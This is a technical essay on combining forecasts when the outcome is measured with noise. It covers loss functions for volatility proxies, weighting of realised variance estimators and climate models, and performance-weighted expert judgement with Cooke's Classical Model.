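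In *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021) score the Survey of Professional Forecasters against the spending estimate, the income estimate and GDPplus, assuming that the errors in these proxies are unpredictable. They expected forecasts made one quarter ahead to beat those made two or four quarters ahead. All three proxies should give that ranking in a long enough record, but the evidence was more convincing with the more precise proxies.

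Noise is harmless only in the outcome variable of a regression. *Network Realized GARCH–Itô Models* (2026) proves that when squared returns replace the true variance as a predictor, the resulting error does not vanish as the record grows. In the example, the coefficient on yesterday's squared return would be only 5/65, or one thirteenth, of the coefficient on yesterday's true variance. The smaller coefficient is right for forecasting from squared returns alone, but it greatly understates how persistent volatility is. *The "Rough" HAR Model* (2026) considers the related possibility that volatility looks erratic from day to day partly because of error in realised variance.

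### Absolute error gives the wrong answer

The proof relies on squared error. Under absolute error, the best forecast is the median, because at the median a slightly higher forecast would be further from the outcome as often as it would be closer. A normally distributed return falls within 0.6745 standard deviations of zero half the time, so the median squared return is 0.6745², or about 0.45, times the true variance. The mean is much higher because a few days have very large returns.

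A forecaster who knew the true variance exactly would minimize the average absolute error against squared returns by forecasting 0.45 times that variance, even though forecasting the full variance would be exactly right.

This can make the weights badly wrong. Suppose forecaster A always gives the true variance and forecaster B always gives half of it. On days with a true variance of 1, the average absolute error against the squared return is 0.97 for A and 0.86 for B. Minimising average absolute error would therefore give B all the weight, or slightly more than all if negative weights are allowed, and a longer record would make the analyst more confident in this wrong answer. Average squared error ranks the forecasters correctly, at 2 for A and 2.25 for B. Chan and Pauwels's result that absolute and squared error lead to the same weights must therefore rest on assumptions that fail here.

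Patton examined nine loss functions that researchers had used to compare volatility forecasts. Only squared error and *QLIKE* (log f + P/f) always made the true variance the best forecast. The table shows the best forecast as a multiple of the true variance for those two and four others, again assuming normal returns and constant variance during the day.

| Loss | Squared return as proxy | Realised variance from 78 returns as proxy |
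|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 1 |
| QLIKE | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute error | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Squared error of standard deviations | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Squared error of logarithms | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| Squared proportional error, (P/f − 1)² | 3 | 1.03 |

The distortions are larger when extreme returns are more common than the normal distribution implies, as they usually are. Patton suggests that this explains why studies using several of these losses often ranked the same forecasts differently. Using five-minute data removes nearly all the distortion in this simple model, but many assets trade too rarely to provide reliable data at that frequency.

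### Which losses survive a noisy proxy

Hansen and Lunde (2006), whose work Patton extended, showed that the ranking is guaranteed to be right if the second derivative of the loss with respect to the target does not depend on the forecast. This derivative measures how sharply the loss curves as the target changes, and noise raises the expected loss by more where the curve is sharper. If the curvature is the same for every forecast, noise raises all their expected losses by the same amount.

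Patton calls a loss *robust* if it ranks any two forecasts the same way whether one uses the true variance or an unbiased proxy. Under some technical conditions, a loss is robust if and only if one can write it as

A(f) + B(P) + K(f) × P,

where K falls as the forecast rises, and A makes the loss smallest when the forecast equals the proxy. The forecast and the proxy appear together only in the last term. Since the noise averages zero whatever the forecast is, replacing Y with P does not change the expected value of that term. The change in B(P) is the same for all forecasts.

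Squared error has this form because it equals f² + P² − 2fP. QLIKE also has this form, with K(f) = 1/f. Patton proved that squared error is the only robust loss that depends solely on the difference between proxy and forecast, and that QLIKE is the only one that depends solely on their ratio. Infinitely many other losses are robust, and some of them are asymmetric, so an asymmetric loss can be used with a noisy proxy if it has this form.

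Hoga and Dimitriadis showed that robust losses preserve the sign of the difference between two forecasts and also its expected size, such as the 0.25 in the example. They also proved that this works only for forecasts of a mean. No loss can reliably compare forecasts of the median or 95th percentile of a target measured with error. Replacing unbiasedness with another assumption about how the proxy resembles the target does not help, unless the two are identical. Hoga and Dimitriadis urge extreme caution about published comparisons that use absolute error for inflation, GDP growth and share price variance.

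Researchers still use absolute error. *Structured SDEs for Realized GARCH* (2026) scores forecasts against a realised measure using absolute error, squared error and QLIKE. If that measure is precise, the distortion from absolute error may be small. *Multivariate GARCH and portfolio variance prediction* (2026) scores forecasts of portfolio variance against both squared returns and realised measures, and warns that absolute error may select the wrong model when the proxy is noisy.

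Absolute error is attractive because a few turbulent days influence it less than they influence squared error. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) describes using it as a common response to extreme observations, which can dominate the average squared error. Patton's robust losses remove the effect of proxy noise on expected loss, but one market crash can still decide which forecast has the smaller average squared error in a particular sample.

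### Robust losses can disagree about the weights

Suppose half of all days are calm, with a variance of 1, and half are turbulent, with a variance of 9. Forecaster A predicts 1 on calm days and 6 on turbulent ones. Forecaster B predicts 2 and 9. So A is right on calm days and B is right on turbulent ones.

With weight w on A, the combined forecast is too high by 1 − w on calm days and too low by 3w on turbulent ones. The average squared error is smallest at w = 0.1. QLIKE depends on ratios, so it penalizes predicting 2 when the variance is 1 more than predicting 6 when it is 9, and the best weight on A rises to about 0.77. Each weight is correct for its own loss, and neither would change if the true variance could be observed.

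Patton found a mild case of this in IBM share prices, using 2,500 days of forecasts ending in December 2003. One forecast was the average squared return over the previous 60 days, and the other came from RiskMetrics, a model that gives more weight to recent days. Under QLIKE, RiskMetrics was significantly better when realised variance was the proxy. Under squared error, the 60-day average did better, though not significantly. Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, show that two robust losses can produce completely contradictory rankings, and they object to using only robust losses. Their finding means the analyst has to choose a loss for reasons unrelated to noise, though it doesn't make absolute error safe to use with a noisy proxy.

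### Combining estimators that use the same prices

A forecast made before trading starts cannot contain the noise in that day's prices, but an estimate of the day's variance made after the market closes can. There are many kinds of realised estimator because prices recorded every few seconds jump around for reasons unrelated to the share's value, and each kind handles these disturbances differently. An analyst may want to average several estimators, but any proxy from the same day uses the same prices and is likely to share some of the estimators' errors.

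For two unbiased estimators with errors e₁ and e₂ and weights that sum to one, scoring against such a proxy changes the weight on estimator 1 by

(Cov(η, e₁) − Cov(η, e₂)) / D,

where D is the variance of the difference between the estimators. With error variances of 1 and 3 and uncorrelated errors, D is 4 and the right weight is 0.75. If the proxy noise has a covariance of 1 with the second error and none with the first, the weight falls to 0.5. If the proxy is simply estimator 2 itself, the covariance is 3 and the weight falls to zero. Estimator 2 then appears to be perfect because the analyst is comparing it with itself.

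Patton and Sheppard (2009) avoid this in *Optimal combinations of realised volatility estimators* by using a later observation. Patton (2011) sets out the method in *Data-based ranking of realised volatility estimators*. Tomorrow's proxy equals today's variance, plus the change in variance from today to tomorrow, plus tomorrow's noise. If nothing known today predicts the change, and tomorrow's noise is unrelated to today's errors, the sum of the change and the noise averages zero regardless of the values of today's estimators. Tomorrow's proxy is then a valid, though noisier, proxy for today's variance, and the proof applies again.

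They applied the method to 32 estimators from eight classes, using IBM prices from 1996 to 2008. No individual estimator was generally more accurate than the plain average of all 32. No single estimator contained all the information in the others either, so the best combination would not put all its weight on one. These results are good evidence for combining estimators, but comparing the average with its components cannot show that equal weights are best.

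*Forecast combination puzzle in the HAR model* compares equal weights with estimated ones for forecasting volatility. The HAR (heterogeneous autoregressive) model is a standard method that predicts realised volatility from its value on the previous day and its averages over the previous week and month. These three predictors can be treated as forecasts that the model combines with weights from ordinary regression. Their simple average often did better than the regression-weighted combination, so the forecast combination puzzle also appears in finance, where daily data provide many more observations than quarterly surveys do.

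### What if tomorrow's change is predictable?

After a turbulent day, volatility tends to fall back towards its usual level, so the overnight change is partly predictable. Suppose the expected deviation from the long-run average shrinks to a fraction p of its size each day. Each estimator's covariance with tomorrow's variance is then p times its covariance with today's, so the general formula C⁻¹ρ gives p times the right weights. Their proportions are correct, and dividing by p corrects their scale. Aruoba and colleagues' GDP model used the same relation between one quarter and the next.

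Forcing the weights to sum to one is less safe. If k₁ and k₂ are the covariances of the two errors with the true variance, the weight on estimator 1 changes by −(1 − p)(k₁ − k₂)/D. With p = 0.9, D = 4 and k₁ − k₂ = 1, the weight falls by only 0.025. Mean reversion therefore seems to be a minor problem for the weights when volatility is persistent, unless some estimators respond much more strongly to the true variance than others.

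Bowers and Heaton (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Competing High-Frequency Estimators of Quadratic Variation*, nevertheless consider the assumption too strong and instead assume that k₁ equals k₂. Each estimator's variance is the target's variance plus 2k plus its own error variance, so the difference between the estimators' variances equals the difference between their error variances, and the more variable estimator has the larger error variance.

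That is enough to determine the best weight if the estimators are unbiased, because, as with GDP, the weight depends only on D and the difference between the error variances. Three different weights were possible for the earlier pair of forecasts, which had variances of 6 and 8 and a covariance of 5. If k₁ equals k₂, the weight on the first must be 0.5 + 2/8, or 0.75, and no proxy is needed.

Bowers and Heaton assume that every estimator responds equally to the true variance. For GDP, such an assumption would be a guess, but they can justify it because they know how their estimators work. The estimators in their class all add up the squared returns from each short interval with a weight of one, and differ only in how they weight products of returns from different intervals. If price movements within the day are unrelated to movements in volatility, these products carry no information about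 the true variance, so the assumption holds. In real markets, volatility often rises when prices fall, but their simulations suggest that this has little effect. The assumption fails if one estimator includes sudden price jumps and another removes them, because the two then measure different targets.

Their method is also better at detecting differences in accuracy. In one simulation with 500 days of data, two estimators were equally biased but one had a moderately larger error variance. Their test detected the difference in 74% of samples and Patton's in 33%. When the proxy errors were four times as large, the rates were 72% and 9%. Patton's method depends heavily on the quality of the next day's proxy, while theirs needs a proxy only to compare biases.

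This may explain a well-known negative result. Liu, Patton and Sheppard (2015), in *Does anything beat 5-minute RV?*, compared almost 400 estimators on 31 assets over 11 years and found little evidence that any beat realised variance from five-minute returns. Bowers and Heaton studied 50 heavily traded US shares from 2010 to 2018. With Patton's test and squared error, they too found nothing better than the five-minute measure, but with their own test they found several estimators that were better for some shares. The most successful, which smooths prices over 300 seconds before calculating returns, beat the five-minute measure for 15 of the 50 shares.

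Taking thirty-minute realised variance as unbiased, they also found evidence that the five-minute version was too high on average for 45 of the 50 shares. A proxy with this bias violates the assumption behind the proof and favours forecasts that are too high. A constant term in the regression protects the weights from a fixed bias but passes that bias on to the combined forecast. The thirty-minute measure reduces the bias but is noisier, so estimating the weights takes more days of data.

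## Climate projections: weighting models by their fit to the past

A volatility analyst who needs another proxy can get one the next day, but anyone choosing weights for projections of late-century warming would have to wait decades.

Climate projections come from climate models, which are computer simulations of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land. Research centres run their models on the same scenarios of future emissions and pool the results in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). CMIP5 and CMIP6 are its fifth and sixth phases. The pooled results form a *multi-model ensemble*, which researchers usually summarise with a plain average, an approach known as "model democracy".

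Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, say that giving every model equal weight assumes the models are reasonably independent, equally plausible and scattered around reality, and that their range represents the real uncertainty. They argue that, strictly speaking, none of this is true. Some models are clearly worse than others, and many share ideas or large parts of their code.

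### Why the target is missing

Write the warming in some future period as

Y = F + N.

F is the *forced response*, the average warming over many hypothetical repeats of Earth with the same emissions but slightly different starting weather. N is *internal variability*, the part that differs from one repeat to the next because the climate system is chaotic. Projections are mainly about F, since N is almost impossible to predict more than a decade ahead.

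Even in 2100 an observer would see only Y, because the Earth's climate can't be rerun the way a model can. A modelling centre can estimate its model's own forced response by restarting the model many times and averaging the runs.

Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020) note in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance* that differences between models account for most of the uncertainty about global temperature, while regional trends depend much more on internal variability.

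### Replicate Earths

Bishop and Abramowitz (2013), in *Climate model dependence and the replicate Earth paradigm*, used hypothetical repeats of Earth's climate as a standard for judging ensembles. A perfect model would produce *replicate Earths*, which have the same forced response as the real Earth but their own internal variability. The observed climate is one member of this set, and the forced response is the average of all the members.

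If internal variability has variance s, the difference between one replicate and the observations has variance 2s, because both contain that variability. The difference between the average of n replicates and the observations has variance s(1 + 1/n), which stays above s however large n is. The differences of two replicates from the observations also have a correlation of one half, because both differences include the Earth's own variability. So a correlation of one half between two models' apparent errors is not evidence that they share code or mistakes.

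Real models don't have these properties, so Bishop and Abramowitz adjust them. They measure the models' dependence by the correlations between their errors, and choose the weights that bring the combination closest to past observations. This is Bates and Granger's approach with the historical record as the outcome. According to BC3Research (2019), Bishop and Abramowitz then transform the ensemble so that its mean and variance relate to observations as those of replicate Earths would.

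The proposal clarifies the purpose of the weights and treats the observed climate as a proxy for the past forced response, with internal variability as the noise. As with volatility, this noise leaves the population-optimal weights unchanged if it is unrelated to the models. But modellers tune their models to the observations, so the models may reflect some of the noise. The weights are also optimal for the past, so using them for 2100 requires assuming that a model's future errors will resemble its past ones.

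### Weights for fit and for independence

Knutti and colleagues use a simpler rule. They choose a few *diagnostics*, which are observable features of the climate that should matter for the projection, and measure how far each model is from the observations and from every other model. Let Dᵢ be the distance of model i from the observations and Sᵢⱼ its distance from model j. The weight of model i is proportional to

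exp(−Dᵢ² / σ_D²) / (1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ² / σ_S²)),

where the sum runs over all the other models. The weights are then scaled to sum to one.

The numerator is larger for models that fit the past better. The denominator is roughly the number of copies of the model in the ensemble, so it is close to 1 for a model unlike any other. If two models are identical, Sᵢⱼ is zero and the exponential is 1, so the denominator is 2 and each copy gets half the weight.

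Suppose models A and B are identical, lie 0.5 from the observations, and project 3 °C of warming. Model C resembles neither, lies 0.75 from the observations, and projects 5 °C. If σ_S is 0.5, the weights depend on σ_D as follows.

| σ_D | Weight on A and B together | Weight on C | Projected warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.0 °C |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 3.4 °C |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 3.8 °C |
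| Very large | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.0 °C |

Removing B would leave the projection unchanged, whereas model democracy would give 3.7 °C with B and 4 °C without it. The choice of σ_D matters much more here. It determines how strongly a poor fit to the past counts against a projection, which we could estimate from a record of past projections and outcomes if we had one.

σ_S sets the distance at which two models count as near-duplicates. If it is very small, the rule treats all models as independent, and if it is very large, it treats all of them as copies. Either way the independence part of the weights becomes equal. Brunner and colleagues set σ_S using repeated runs of the same model, which they know to be copies apart from internal variability.

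Similar output is an imperfect sign that models are dependent. Knutti and colleagues concede that two independent models could grow more alike because both have become more accurate, and the rule would then penalise them. They expect little harm as long as models are much further from the observations than duplicates are from each other. Other methods do the opposite and reward models close to the ensemble average. As with any panel of forecasts, agreement alone is not enough to determine which treatment is right.

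The main example is Arctic sea ice in September. The weighting used four diagnostics: the ice's average extent, its trend, monthly temperatures, and the year-to-year variability of those temperatures. Some models had almost no September ice today, which makes it hard to justify giving them equal weight, and others had more in 2100 than the Arctic has now. Under a moderate emissions scenario, the weighted projection was close to ice-free by 2100, with a range of zero to about 4 million square kilometres, while the range of the unweighted ensemble was too wide to be conclusive.

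### Projected global warming with and without weights

Brunner and colleagues applied an updated version of the method to 129 runs of 33 CMIP6 models. Several of these models simulated more warming than almost all of their predecessors, so it mattered whether they were realistic.

The most obvious diagnostic is the warming trend since 1980, because models that warmed faster in the past tend to warm faster in the future. But the trend is also the diagnostic most affected by internal variability. Runs of one model differed in their trends about as much as different models did, so by chance a good model can miss the observed trend or a poor one can match it. Brunner and colleagues gave the trend half the weight in the performance measure and split the other half between the geographical patterns of temperature and air pressure and their variability.

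The weights do not include each model's error in average global temperature, because that error is unrelated to how much warming the model projects. The error matters a great deal for Arctic ice, however, since ice melts at a fixed temperature.

| Warming from 1995–2014 to 2081–2100 | Plain average | Weighted average | Weighted likely range (66%) | Change in width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
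| Very high emissions | 4.1 °C | 3.7 °C | 3.1–4.6 °C | −13% |
| Low emissions | 1.1 °C | 1.0 °C | 0.7–1.4 °C | −24% |

The best-fitting model received about four times an equal share of the weight, and the three worst each received less than a twentieth of an equal share. Weighting lowered the projected warming mainly because the models that warm most fitted the past poorly. A standard measure of how much a model warms is its *transient climate response*, the warming by the time carbon dioxide has doubled after rising 1% a year. All models with a response above 2.5 °C received less than an equal share.

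To check the discount for duplicates, Brunner and colleagues treated one run of a model as if it were a separate model. For MIROC6, a Japanese model unlike the others, the original's weight fell by almost half, as it should. For a German model with several close relatives, the weight fell by only about 20%, and the relatives, most of which share components with it, lost some weight too.

### One model plays the Earth

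Forecasters would normally test such weights by using old data to predict recent outcomes. Knutti and colleagues explain why this is rarely possible for climate. The record up to 1990, say, is short and of limited quality, and by 2020 the forced response may not yet be clearly distinguishable from variability. Modellers have also seen the data since 1990 already, and a single outcome is weak evidence of skill.

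The usual substitute is the *perfect-model test*:

1. Pick one model and treat its simulated past as if it were the observed past.
2. Weight the remaining models by their distance from that past.
3. Compare their weighted projection with the future that the chosen model simulates.
4. Repeat with each model in turn.

The test gives analysts an outcome for every trial, so they can use it to choose σ_D. If σ_D is too small, a few models get nearly all the weight and the projected range becomes too narrow. For sea ice, Knutti and colleagues wanted the 5–95% range to contain the simulated outcome about 90% of the time, and the smallest σ_D that achieved this was 0.37. When they kept only one model per institution, so that a model's outcome was not predicted from its close relatives, the value rose to 0.57 and the ranges became about 20% wider. Choosing σ_D to maximise the correlation between projected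 and simulated outcomes would have led to a smaller value and more overconfident projections.

Brunner and colleagues also ran a harder test in which 27 CMIP5 models took turns standing in for the Earth and the CMIP6 models supplied the projections. They excluded CMIP6 models directly related to the one standing in for the Earth. Their score assessed the whole projected distribution, not just its average. Weighting improved the median score by about 12% to 22% compared with equal weights, depending on the scenario and period. It made the projection worse in about 15% of cases, by up to about 25%. In the worst case, the method lowered the projection because of the stand-in model's simulated past, but that model then warmed more than the unweighted average.

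The largest improvements tended to come from models far from the ensemble average. Brunner and colleagues expect the real climate to be closer to that average, partly because modellers tune their models to observations. The average improvement may therefore overstate how much weighting improves projections of the real climate.

A more basic limitation is that the test compares models with another model, so it measures matching. It is evidence about recovery only if the Earth relates to the models as they relate to each other. Weigel, in *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*, calls this the assumption that the Earth and the models are exchangeable, and contrasts it with "truth plus error", in which each model equals the truth plus its own error. If 33 models have a standard deviation of 0.9 °C, the plain average should miss the truth by about 0.9 °C under exchangeability,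 but by only about 0.16 °C if the models are the truth plus independent errors. Weigel finds it hard to judge which view is more appropriate for climate change.

Neither version of the test can reveal an error that all models share. Suppose every model omits a feedback that has had no visible effect so far but will add 0.5 °C by the end of the century, and that the weighted projection of 3.7 °C would otherwise be right. Actual warming would be 4.2 °C, so the weighted projection would be 0.5 °C too low, and the plain average of 4.1 °C only 0.1 °C too low. The results of the perfect-model tests would not change, because the model standing in for the Earth omits the feedback too.

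Knutti and colleagues accept that shared structural errors, duplicated models or too few models can make the test results look better than they should. They regard passing as necessary, but not as proof that a method works. That seems right, because there is little reason to trust a method to predict the Earth's climate if it fails to predict one model from the others. The test also exposes diagnostics that are unrelated to the projection.

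### Does a good fit to the past carry over?

For global temperature, there is a physical reason to expect that a model's fit to the past indicates, at least partly, how accurate its projections will be. A model that responds too strongly to greenhouse gases should already have warmed too much. *Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming* finds that the warming trend from 1970 to 2014 is well correlated with later warming across the CMIP6 models, and a weighting method based on that trend did well in perfect-model tests.

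Elsewhere the evidence for weighting models by their past fit is weaker. Weigel cites several studies that found only a weak relation between how well models simulate the present climate and what they project, and one that found that skill persisted only slightly during the past century. A simplified treatment of clouds, for instance, might work well today but fail in a warmer world. Feedbacks in the carbon cycle are small now but could become important. Which model fits best also depends on the variable, the region and the measure of fit.

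The same weights may therefore help with one quantity and not another. *To What Extent Does Discounting ‘Hot’ Climate Models Improve the Predictive Skill* examines whether weights based on past global temperature improve projections of other variables, such as rainfall, and finds that the answer depends on the case.

### When wrong weights are worse than equal ones

In *Risks of model weighting in multi-model climate projections*, Weigel, Knutti and colleagues (2010) used seasonal forecasts, which can be checked against outcomes, to warn about the risks of weighting climate models. They combined two systems that predict summer temperatures a month ahead. Equal weights did better than either system alone, and weights estimated from 40 years of data did better still. But weights estimated from fewer than 20 years of data did worse than equal weights. Late-century projections have no comparable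 record from which to estimate weights.

With a simple mathematical model of two climate models, they then showed that wrong weights can raise the error above that of equal weights by more than the best weights could lower it. This follows from the squared-error formula for two forecasts. Reversing the best weights, so that they favour the wrong model by the same amount, puts them twice as far from the best weights as equal weights are. The excess error grows with the square of that distance, so it is four times as large. Relative to equal weights, the reversed weights therefore raise the error by three times as much as the best weights lower it. In the earlier example with error variances of 1 and 3, the best weights lower the combined error variance by 0.25 and the reversed weights raise it by 0.75. An analyst who must choose between weights this unequal and equal ones needs to be more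 than 75% sure which model is better.

Weigel and colleagues found that weighting is most dangerous when internal variability is high. In the same example, suppose each centre supplies a single run, whose own variability adds 4 to its error variance. The error variances become 5 and 7, and the best weights move to 0.58 and 0.42. These weights lower the combined error variance only slightly, from 3 with equal weights to 2.92. An analyst who still used 0.75 and 0.25 would raise it to 3.25, despite having correctly identified the better model.

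Knutti contributed to both this work and the later paper in favour of weighting, and the two conflict less than their titles suggest. Weigel and colleagues left open the use of weights based on performance, but wanted a clear relation between what we observe and what we project. They thought equal weights might be better for many applications where that relation is missing. Knutti and colleagues reply that the relation exists for some projections, such as sea ice. They suggest asking which models are adequate for a particular projection instead of which is best overall.

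They also argue that irrelevant diagnostics do limited damage in a large ensemble, because they amount to random weights. Simple arithmetic supports this. If models have independent errors with variance 1 and all sets of weights are equally likely, switching from equal to random weights raises the average error variance from 0.5 to 0.67 with two models, but only from 0.03 to 0.06 with 33. The argument does not cover weights that put nearly everything on a few models, or diagnostics that mislead systematically.

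Shrinkage towards equal weights needs less confidence than full weighting. Let p be the probability that the analyst favours the right model, and suppose the analyst moves a fraction t of the way from equal weights to the supposed best ones. The expected change in error variance, compared with equal weights, is the gain from perfect weights multiplied by

t² − 2t(2p − 1).

The best choice of t is 2p − 1. At p = 0.6, in the example with variances 1 and 3, using the full weights raises the expected error variance from 1 to 1.15, while moving a fifth of the way from equal weights to the full weights lowers it to 0.99. The gain is small, but the result agrees with Knutti and colleagues' view that the best strength of weighting is often between equal and aggressive weighting.

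Equal weights are not neutral either. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* that researchers often use ensembles expecting the models to be independent estimates. If one centre submits three versions of a model, equal weighting gives it three times the weight of a centre that submits one. Weigel also acknowledges this problem, which is a good reason to discount duplicates even when nobody knows which model is best.

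### Research and practice in 2025 and 2026

The U.S. Global Change Research Program weighted models by skill and independence in its Fourth National Climate Assessment, based on how they performed over North America. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, used observations to constrain some of the projections in its sixth assessment report of 2021. According to *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), these were its ranges for global surface temperature, ocean heat uptake and sea-level rise. Rainfall, atmospheric circulation and extremes remain difficult to constrain robustly, and there is no consensus on how to use present-day observations more broadly.

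Equal weighting is still used. *How to judge a model beauty contest?* attributes this to habit and convenience, and describes a simpler alternative, screening out models by their transient climate response. Screening gives some models a weight of zero and the rest equal weights, so it relies on the same assumption about how the past relates to the future as finer weights do.

Researchers still disagree about how to calculate weights. Wootten, Massoud and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing sensitivities of climate model weighting to multiple methods, variables, and domains*, found that projections for the south-central United States changed with the weighting strategy. Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson (2026), in *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles*, distinguish rules that score each model separately, like Knutti and colleagues', from rules that choose the weights whose average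 is closest to the observations. They argue that the second kind needs no separate discount for duplicate models.

Suppose two identical models are 1 °C too warm and a third is 1 °C too cold. All three fit equally well, so scoring them separately, without reducing the weight of duplicates, gives each a third of the weight and leaves the average 0.33 °C too warm. Choosing the weights so that the average fits the observations gives half the weight to the cold model and half to the identical pair, which removes the error. Equal weights on a model 3 °C too warm and another 3 °C too cold would also remove the error, but errors that cancel today may not cancel in 2100.

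Grusdt and colleagues' method produces a distribution of plausible weights, and its starting assumptions affect how uncertain the projection looks. One apparently neutral assumption is that all sets of weights that sum to one are equally likely. With 38 models, this gives weighted averages with a standard deviation only about 16% as large as that of the models themselves, before any data are used. The starting distribution that Grusdt and colleagues prefer raises this to about 71%. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) also uses Bayesian methods to weight models.

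Others doubt that any weights are justified. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) argues that nobody has shown that good performance on historical data implies skill in predicting the future climate. It adds that an average's tendency to beat its typical member may follow from algebra alone. As with the two GDP estimates, averaging guarantees this gain whatever the outcome, so seeing it in past data isn't evidence that equal weights are best.

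*Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) cites the IPCC's statement that no universal, robust weighting method is available, and discusses choosing policies without weights. A policy's *regret* under a given model is how much worse it would do than the best policy if that model were right. The *minimax-regret* rule picks the policy whose largest regret across the models is smallest. This avoids judging how probable each model is, but it makes the choice of models more important, because one extreme model can determine the result. Someone must still decide whether to include a model that fits the past badly.

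## Expert panels: weights earned on questions with known answers

Researchers can compare a climate model's simulated past with observations, but a glaciologist who estimates how much ice Greenland will lose by 2100 usually has no comparable record of past estimates to check. In the 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues developed a way to create such a record, called the *Classical Model*. Experts answer the target questions along with seed questions, which come from their own field and have known answers, and their weights depend on how they do on the seed questions. The name comes from classical hypothesis testing, because the method treats each expert as a hypothesis to test against data. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that the method played a key part in decisions during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

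*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) uses the Classical Model to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. It compares this approach to weighting climate models by their skill in reproducing the past.

### What the experts answered

In 2018, twenty-two experts each attended one of two workshops, held in Washington and near London. After a group discussion, each expert privately gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question. An expert's 5th percentile is the value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below.

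The target questions concerned snowfall, meltwater runoff and the discharge of ice into the sea. The experts answered them for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, at two levels of warming and four dates from 2050 to 2300, making 72 quantities in all. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* reprints the question of how many millimetres Greenland's runoff would add to sea level by 2100 if the world warmed by 5 °C.

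There were also 16 seed questions. Good seed questions are about measurements that will soon be available, or existing data that experts are unlikely to know by heart. An earlier ice sheet study, for example, asked how much mass Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps had gained or lost in 2009–10.

The researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the target questions, which left 20.

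### The calibration score

An expert's three percentiles divide the possible values into four bands, which should contain the true answer with probabilities p of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. Let N be the number of seed questions and sₖ the share of true answers that fell in band k. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, measures the mismatch by

L = 2N Σₖ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ),

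which is zero if the shares equal the stated probabilities. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, L approximately follows a standard distribution, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a draw from that distribution would be at least as large as L:

C = P(χ² ≥ L).

The table gives the score for several possible results on 16 seed questions.

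| True answers in the four bands | L | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 7, 7, 1 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 2, 6, 6, 2 | 2.95 | 0.40 |
| 3, 5, 5, 3 | 8.57 | 0.036 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16.3 | 0.001 |

The score falls very quickly as more answers land outside the expert's 90% range. Such overconfidence is common. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 panels were statistically accurate.

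Excessive caution lowers the score much less. An expert whose ranges are so wide that all 16 answers fall inside them, eight on each side of the median, still scores 0.34. The method therefore needs a second score that favours narrow ranges.

### The information score

For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. Let rₖ be the share of that interval's length that lies in an expert's band k. If the analyst spreads each band's probability evenly across the band, the expert's information on that question is

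I = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ).

The information score is the average of I over the questions. Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 100. An expert whose percentiles fall at 30, 50 and 70 gets an information score of 0.55, and one whose percentiles fall at 40, 50 and 60 gets 1.15, so halving the width of the range roughly doubles the score in this example. The true answer has little effect on the score because it can only change the length of the interval. An expert can therefore score highly with narrow ranges that are completely wrong.

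### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to C × I if C is above a cutoff, and zero otherwise. The example uses three invented experts and a cutoff of 0.01.

| Expert | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.3 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.036 | 2.0 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.001 | 2.5 | below cutoff | 0 |

Information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores can differ by a factor of a million. An overconfident expert therefore can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

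Without the cutoff, expert C would still get less than half a per cent of the weight. The cutoff is there to encourage experts to answer honestly. Cooke proved that with a cutoff, experts who want as much weight as possible can do no better in the long run than to state the percentiles they believe. The proof requires some cutoff but does not specify its value. Bamber and colleagues chose 0.01, a conventional threshold in statistics, partly to include experts from both workshops.

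The weights then apply to whole probability distributions. If A gives a 10% chance that the sea will rise by more than a metre and B gives 30%, the combined probability is 0.88 × 10% + 0.12 × 30%, or about 12%.

### Weighted and unweighted sea level

Eight of the 20 experts passed the cutoff, six from the Washington workshop and two from the London one. Two of the eight received weights of 0.30 and 0.28, and the other six received between 0.03 and 0.11 each.

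Bamber and colleagues make two comparisons with equal weights in their supplement. The first covers only the eight experts who passed and uses their judgements about how the processes are related, such as how likely extreme runoff is to coincide with extreme discharge. The second treats the processes as independent and compares all 20 experts with the two who remain when the cutoff is chosen to maximise the combination's own score. The figures are for 5 °C of warming and exclude the ice loss that would occur anyway if the 2000–2010 rate continued.

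| Combination | Rise by 2100, median (90% range) | Rise by 2300, median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight experts, performance weights | 43 cm (−1 to 170) | 202 cm (−9 to 966) |
| Eight experts, equal weights | 46 cm (−1 to 179) | 214 cm (−3 to 1,070) |
| Two experts, performance weights | 51 cm (1 to 130) | 250 cm (19 to 663) |
| All 20 experts, equal weights | 81 cm (12 to 177) | 414 cm (72 to 936) |

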